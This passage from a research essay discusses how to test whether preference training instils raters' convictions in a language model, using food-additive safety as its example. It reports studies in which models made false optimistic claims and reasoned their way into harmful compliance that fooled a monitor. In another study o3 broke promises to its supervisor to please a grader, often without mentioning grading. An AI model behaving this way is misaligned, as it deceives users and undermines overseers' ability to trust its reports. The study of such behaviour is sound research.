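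So the customers pass the uncertainty test that the trained model fails. Their preference for the optimistic answer disappeared when they learned the facts, while the model kept making optimistic claims with the facts in its instructions. Evidence that a value directly affects a trained model's answers is therefore not evidence that it directly affected any rater's reasoning. Raters who would never knowingly reward a falsehood can still produce a model that behaves this way if they judge answers they cannot check. The researchers chose to collect feedback before customers knew the outcome because they wanted to show the effect of doing so. A company that made the same choice without thinking about it could be accused of the negligence discussed earlier.

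These customers also don't represent all raters. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, and a toxicologist hired to judge answers about additives would often know which answer was right. Training on labels from raters like these might produce a smaller gap between belief and claim, or none.

### How far the belief measurements can be trusted

The yes-or-no question had no "not specified" option, so the model had to guess when the list didn't mention a feature. A positive claim in those cases does not clearly contradict the model's belief. The cases where the feature was listed as missing give better evidence. Even then, the model had to do little more than read a line in its instructions to answer the question, which is much easier than judging the combined evidence from several toxicology studies.

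Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. *Resisting Correction* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.035) between the probability of a three-billion-parameter Llama model's answer and whether the answer was correct. The shopping models' probabilities were evidently more informative, since they correlated with the models' claims at about 0.62 before training. But preference training can shift such measurements. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared successive training stages of four open models and found that their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 points higher after preference training than before. A tester who saw a probability change after training could mistake this general effect for a changed belief about additives.

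Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards to models that now gave the same verdict every time. The probe still distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. The training rewarded answers that a program could check rather than answers that raters liked, so the result parallels the shopping experiment but does not replicate it. Both show a separation between belief and output, but they measure belief differently.

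The same paper also describes work in which task-specific probes could still separate honest from dishonest computer code after training, while probes for deception in general did much worse. A probe for the additive question should therefore be built from statements about toxicology. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared probe scores with whether models defended a statement when challenged, using 15 personas and 120 statements for each. Plausible statements might score higher and be defended more strongly regardless of training, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each score. That precaution would suit the additive question too.

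Model size is another limit. The shopping models had seven and eight billion parameters, and today's leading models are far more capable. Liang and colleagues did calculate the index for two larger models on a different set of scenarios, and got 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These high figures reveal little about preference training, because the researchers had no earlier versions of the models to compare. They also used only scenarios that stated the product's flaw as a fact. Belief in a stated fact has little reason to vary, so it would not correlate strongly with anything.

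### Changing the stakes

Varying the harm of an error can sometimes separate a weak value in a direct role from a slightly stricter standard, which varying the evidence cannot do. For example, suppose one reasoner fears only false assurances (*c* = 9, *b* = 0), while another fears them less but also dislikes the conclusion (*c* = 4, *b* = −0.5). Under the formula for raters, both accept that the additive is safe when the probability of its being safe is above 0.9. The table shows how their cut-offs move when the harm of a false assurance changes and the dislike does not.

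| Harm of a false assurance | Cut-off for fear of error alone | Cut-off for fear of error and dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A tenth as great | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |

A tester can distinguish dislike of a conclusion from fear of error by lowering the stakes. When a mistake would harm nobody, someone who only fears mistakes has no reason to hold back, but someone who dislikes the conclusion still does. For example, the tester could ask, as a pub quiz question, about an additive that manufacturers stopped using decades ago. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the fear of error becomes strong enough to hide the dislike.

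This works only if the model responds to stakes, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with the same scoring rule as *Honesty over Accuracy*, varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91 per cent confident. Yet the penalty hardly changed how often the models answered or how confident they said they were. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 per cent, and only about a quarter of its decisions to answer or abstain were correct given that confidence. When the researchers made those decisions for it by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence, most of its losses disappeared.

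The researchers concede that the models' stated confidence might have differed from whatever guided them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* largely removes this difficulty by telling the model the probability that its answer is correct. On a scale where 1 means following the stated threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, twelve versions of small open models averaged 0.037. Wording mattered far more than the threshold. Adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

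Some larger models do better. The same paper cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they would still have scored better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" to penalties stated in the prompt, but training with a fixed penalty produced models suited to that penalty, and these specialists outperformed a single model trained to adjust to several. These results suggest that training may not preserve the indirect role that concern about harm plays in a careful rater's reasoning. The rater demands more evidence where an error would be worse, but the model may learn one level of caution and apply it regardless of the harm an error would do.

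Points in a prompt are a poor substitute for a described harm. A model that does not respond to a 100-point penalty might still be more careful about baby food. But if a model's doubts about additives do not depend on the stakes, a tester cannot conclude that it is biased against additives, because it may be insensitive to stakes on every subject.

### A test for the additive

No experiment described here involved a moral or political conviction. To test one, a developer would start with raters who have stated their views on industrial food before seeing any answers, as PRISM's participants stated their values. The developer would then train three models from the same reference model:

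- one on all the raters' labels
- one with the distrustful raters' labels replaced by an equal number from other raters, so that both models learn from the same amount of data
- one on labels that all the raters gave after reading an independent toxicologist's verdict on each pair of answers

The third model is based on the idea of feedback after the purchase. If its slant disappears, the raters had probably misjudged the evidence. If the slant remains although the raters accept the verdict, they seem to prefer doubtful answers about additives even when they know better, and their conviction directly affected their reasoning.

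Each model would then answer the same question with no studies, one weak study, one good study, several good studies, and a body of evidence that toxicologists agree is conclusive. The question should define "safe" as a measurable risk. Some questions should be about invented additives, so that the models can't have learned about them in pre-training, and some should come with conclusive evidence of harm, to check that the models can also recognise danger. The answer format must stay the same throughout, because a single line about abstaining can strongly change the results.

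To measure belief, the tester could ask the model for a probability in a separate conversation and use a probe fitted to toxicology statements before preference training. To connect belief with action, the tester could use the method from *Beyond Belief* (2026), in which a model first rates a claim on a seven-point scale. A named person with something at stake then asks for practical help that depends on the claim. Here, a parent might ask whether to throw away a cupboard full of food containing the additive. A model that rated the additive as safe and then told the parent to throw the food away would show the same kind of gap as the shop assistants.

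The most important comparison is between the first two models when the evidence is conclusive and both rate the additive as almost certainly safe. If the model trained on all the labels still gives more doubtful answers, the raters' distrust influences its assertions in the way a direct role would. If it gives more doubtful answers only when the evidence is weaker, and the two models' beliefs match, a stricter standard is the simpler explanation. If its belief is lower at every level of evidence, training has changed how it assesses the studies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in doubtful answers from 10 to 20 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, the tester would need about 200 independent questions for each model. Detecting a conviction that changed only one answer in a hundred would take many thousands, and a developer would have to decide whether an effect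 of that size was worth that much testing.

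## Testing whether the value spreads and shows in the model's reasoning

A model that keeps doubting one additive, whatever the evidence, may have learned only a stock answer to one kind of question. If training has instead given it the raters' distrust as a value of its own, that distrust should also affect its answers on related topics that no rater judged. It might also appear in the reasoning the model writes before answering, and the model might be able to report it when asked. Testers can check for all three, but a model can pass or fail each test for reasons unrelated to whether it holds the value.

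### Whether differences between raters reach the model

A value can spread from raters' labels only if differences between raters reach the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

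The researchers then used DPO to tune seven language models on ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models tuned on men's, by 3.5 percentage points. For emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. One possible explanation is that the groups applied different standards. Raters who readily call an answer emotionally aware approve answers that stricter raters reject, so their ratings train a model less strongly toward emotional awareness.

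These group differences stayed within the quality the models were learning. For example, models tuned on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity from models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Yet tuning on emotional awareness did affect toxicity. When Ali and colleagues used the full set of emotional-awareness ratings, emotional awareness rose by 8.3 points and toxicity fell by about 14.6. If the 4.9-point gap in emotional awareness between the liberal and conservative models had spread in the same proportion, they would have differed by about 8.6 points in toxicity, and the study was sensitive enough to detect a difference of 3.5. The disagreement between liberals and conservatives therefore apparently did not affect toxicity, although something common to the ratings did.

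The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of rater group. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untuned models, whereas training on majority votes lowered it by 15.8. This 8.4-point gap is more than twice the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 22.9 points even though it leaves one label per answer, so the advantage of keeping disagreement probably did not come from having more labels. Developers may therefore affect the model more through how they combine ratings than by recruiting a different group.

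The ratings covered toxicity and emotional awareness, not facts, so this experiment cannot show that a conviction about food would change a model's account of toxicology. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably, so it is hard to attribute a group's effect to a shared conviction.

*PRISM-X* suggests that training may pick up little that is specific to one rater. Two years after giving their original ratings, 530 participants returned to talk to models trained on those ratings. They preferred these models to a generic one, but a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everybody's. Either the raters shared most of the preferences the models learned, or the method was poor at learning individual differences. Both trained models had also become more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

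### A wider shift from slanted answers

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, got a very different result when they tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They trained one model on answers that leaned right, favouring free markets and low public spending, and another on answers that leaned left. Both sets of answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and never mentioned a party or politician. After training, the two models moved in opposite political directions on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and even on everyday subjects such as holiday plans. Another language model scored the political lean of their answers from 0 to 100. The right-leaning model moved about 19 points to the right and the left-leaning one about 17 to the left, averaged over subjects outside economics.

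Effects were smaller in some of the other checks. On an existing set of opinion-survey questions, a partisan score that was 0.05 before tuning fell to 0.01 in the right-leaning model and rose to 0.07 in the left-leaning one. With an equal amount of ordinary training data mixed in, the right-leaning model shifted significantly in only two of ten subjects, though the left-leaning model still shifted significantly in all ten.

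The main difference from Ali and colleagues' experiment is the training data. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to imitate complete answers written from one point of view, including their tone and choice of examples. A preference label only ranks two answers, which may differ in many ways unrelated to politics. If distrustful raters had written example answers about additives, a model trained on them might well have learned a general outlook. It is less likely to learn one from the raters' choices between answers written by someone else or by another model.

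But the two experiments also differed in their subjects, their models and how widely they looked for effects, so the training method may not explain the whole contrast. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) helps because it used both methods on the same material, drawn from American opinion surveys. For each question, the researchers paired a reply arguing for a group's most common answer with a reply arguing for a different one. They tuned four models for each of 13 groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and people on low incomes, either on the preferred replies alone or by DPO on the pairs.

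Tuning on a group's preference pairs moved the models toward that group's opinions on survey questions they had not been trained on. On questions where groups disagreed, models tuned by DPO chose their own group's most common answer 40.6 per cent of the time and another group's 28.0 per cent. Before tuning, both figures were 29.1 per cent. Training on the preferred replies alone produced a smaller gap, 37.7 against 30.3 per cent. It also made all 52 versions more direct, by more than a point on a five-point scale, whereas DPO changed their style little.

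Preference labels can therefore transmit a stance to new questions, at least when every pair sets one stance against another. Zhao and colleagues also found some effects beyond surveys. They showed the models forum posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these people to be in the wrong. Republican-tuned models affirmed the writers less than the original models did in all four cases, and Democrat-tuned models affirmed them more in three of the four. The researchers suggest that a model trained on one side's view of family obligations may judge a family quarrel differently, which would be a transferred moral stance and not just greater deference to the writer. They did not test this explanation, and all their models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

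*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* used pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, selecting those in which only one answer expressed a given value. Ordinary raters seldom see pairs this clear. If raters had rejected the answer expressing the value, the researchers reversed the label, so that every label favoured the value. Even so, training alone raised the share of texts expressing the chosen value only from 2.8 to 4.3 per cent in an already instruction-tuned Llama model. Adding a system prompt that asked for the value raised it to 21.5 per cent.

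Combining training with prompting had side effects. Models trained for justice often expressed fairness too, and those trained for creativity often expressed innovation. Training for empathy or honesty made models refuse more harmful requests, while models trained for creativity refused fewer than even those trained for violence or deception. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss a change in the model's outlook. However, the study counted a value as present whenever a text expressed it, which does not show that the model reasoned with it.

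### What spread can show

If a preference spreads to other cases, the model hasn't just memorised a verdict on one additive. But a value may not be responsible, because word associations can spread too. Graham and colleagues found that the right-leaning models more often chose to turn right at a fork and the left-leaning models more often chose left, though valuing free markets is no reason to turn right. The models showed no such preference between east and west, so the researchers think this effect may depend on a shallow association between words.

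Tone can spread in a similar way. The researchers also rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. After training on these, GPT-4.1 became 48 points more credulous about health on a 100-point scale and challenged users' dangerous delusions less. It also moved 27 points on control questions, so perhaps half of the shift had little to do with health. Raters who liked this tone could spread suspicion of additives even if they never preferred a false statement about one.

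A tester could distinguish a value from an association by asking about one substance under two names, such as ascorbic acid and vitamin C. A model that has only learned to react to chemical-sounding names should express more doubt about ascorbic acid, even when the question explains that the two are the same. Someone who distrusts industrial additives would have no reason to treat them differently once they knew this, provided the source and use were the same. The tester could then keep the name fixed and vary whether the substance was made in a factory or extracted from a plant.

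A value may also fail to spread because it is narrow. A rater might object only to artificial colours in children's sweets and have no view about preservatives. The tester has to know what the raters cared about before deciding which new questions should show the effect.

### Reasoning towards a chosen conclusion

Written reasoning could show how a value affects the answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small Llama model by rewarding one kind of choice, then instructed it to make the opposite choice. In one setting, they rewarded the model for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, then instructed it to favour the later payoff. In another, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, then instructed it to respond safely.

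As training progressed, the models followed these instructions less and argued more often that their answers complied. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts with a desired conclusion, emphasises what supports it and downplays what does not. This resembles a value in a direct role, because the desired conclusion determines how the reasoner weighs the arguments for and against it.

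The set-up may have encouraged rationalisation. In the settings about payoffs and risk, the prompt first asked the model what it thought the correct response was, then told it to work through the instructions. When the researchers only told models to follow the instructions, motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, though less smoothly. A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. One researcher also scored 50 examples by hand and was within one point of the larger model's score on 46 of them.

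Language models do not seem to engage in motivated reasoning in every setting. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with models that had no assigned persona, and did not find the human pattern. This makes it more plausible that training caused the behaviour Howe and Carroll observed, although their comparison of the same model at successive stages is stronger evidence. However, their rewards favoured particular recommendations and did not involve any rater's factual beliefs.

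A model trained by distrustful raters might reason similarly about additives without mentioning distrust. It could criticise reassuring studies for their small samples and overlook the same flaw in alarming ones. A tester could detect this by inventing pairs of studies with identical methods and opposite results. Suppose the model objects to the sample size in 70 per cent of the reassuring studies and 30 per cent of the alarming ones, whereas a model trained without the distrustful raters objects to 50 per cent of each. The raters' labels would then have changed how the model assesses evidence in its written reasoning, though each objection might look reasonable on its own. Such reasoning can mislead readers. Howe and Carroll found that a small monitoring model sometimes recognised a violation from the answer alone but approved it after reading the reasoning.

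### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The main objection to this test is that written reasoning may have little effect on the answer, as Millière suspected of DeepSeek's R1. Howe and Carroll point out that this problem is separate from motivated reasoning, because reasoning can be recorded accurately and still be biased.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and recording how the probabilities of the possible answers change. If a model gives answer B a probability of 0.80 with its full reasoning and 0.78 with none, the reasoning contributed almost nothing. If the probability starts at 0.40 and rises as the model discusses the studies, the reasoning probably matters. As the title indicates, rewarding a model for correct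 answers does not guarantee that its answers will depend on its written reasoning. Supervised training before reinforcement learning improved scores on this measure.

Distrust could affect the answer before the model writes anything, so a low score would not rule it out. A high score would not show that the model has written down every influence, because its answer might depend entirely on the four studies it discusses while distrust determined which four it chose. A tester should therefore combine this measure with the paired studies, where the model can't choose which evidence to consider.

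### Holding a value and predicting a rater

A model might express doubt because it distrusts additives, or only because it predicts that raters will reward doubt. It is hard to tell which from the answers alone, because training rewards the same answers in both cases.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but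 could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. If the late version had simply valued honesty or finishing tasks, the documents should have made little difference. If it had been trying to do what OpenAI's leadership wanted, it should have broken its promise more often when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

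Højmark and colleagues used this procedure because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise a test and behave accordingly. The model may also infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, so the documents describe the grader and somebody else as wanting different things. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but it had difficulty with the one trained to please users.

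A tester could adapt the method to the additive by inventing documents about what raters and the developer want. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the model also has conclusive evidence that the additive is safe.

| What determines the answer | Raters want doubt, the developer wants reassurance | Raters want reassurance, the developer wants doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | A | A |
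| The model's own distrust of additives | B | B |
| Its prediction of what raters will reward | B | A |
| Its prediction of what the developer wants | A | B |

A model in the third row would treat the raters' distrust as a fact about raters. If any value directly entered its reasoning, it would be approval or reward, since the model would gain by choosing B whether or not the additive was safe. Such a model might stop doubting additives if it believed that different people were judging it, or that nobody was. Real models may fall between the rows, and the same model may predict graders in one setting and not in another. The experiments on o3 concerned coding and tasks involving deception, where graders are often easy to recognise, so we cannot infer from them how often models predict graders when answering health questions.

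A model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it is responding to graders. On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of cases and took actions aimed at them in 39 to 42 per cent. In at least 7 per cent of cases, therefore, they must have taken such an action without mentioning graders in writing. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that such unwritten information can affect what a model does.

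### Asking the model about its preferences

The simplest test is to ask the model what it values. To find out whether its reply is right, researchers have trained in preferences that they can check. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For Macbeth, for example, the models chose between flats that differed in ceiling height and four other features. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100 and trained the models on the resulting choices, but never included the weights in the training data.

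The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate how heavily it weighed each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the preference training, the models' reports had almost no correlation with those estimated weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just guessing what most people like. Training them to report some of the characters' weights raised the correlations for other characters to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

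A model can act on a preference before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and tested them during training. Early on, the largest model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but not to report their preferences accurately. A model that denies distrusting additives may therefore still have a distrust that affects its answers but be unable to report it.

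An accurate report can also have several explanations. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models on choices may also have taught them to describe those choices without introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter standard, under which introspection requires both information about the model's internal states that is not available from the input and a representation of those states as such. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large could be reliable without meeting the second requirement. Singh and colleagues say Plunkett's experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge.

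This standard is probably stricter than necessary for someone investigating a slant. People can hold values without observing themselves doing so, and a model's report of its values is useful if it depends on whatever produces the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues looked for that dependence in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. They estimated how much each part of a small trained addition to the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08, which is evidence that their choices and reports had a common cause. The study used simple planted preferences, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for a conviction absorbed from raters.

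Even an accurate report doesn't show whether the value is the model's own. The models in these experiments described how they would choose for Macbeth, and someone can describe Macbeth's taste in flats without sharing it. Likewise, a model could accurately describe a distrust that it attributes to its raters.

Asking a model whether it distrusts additives would be a poor test because many people do, and the model could guess the expected answer. It would be better to ask how much weight it gives to a study's size, its length and whether a manufacturer paid for it. The tester could also estimate these weights from the model's choices between invented studies, and ask the reference model the same questions for comparison. It would help to train a copy of the model to weigh these features by randomly chosen amounts, then check that it can report those amounts. If it cannot, there is little reason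 to believe the original model's report that it ignores who paid for a study, and the weights estimated from its choices are better evidence.
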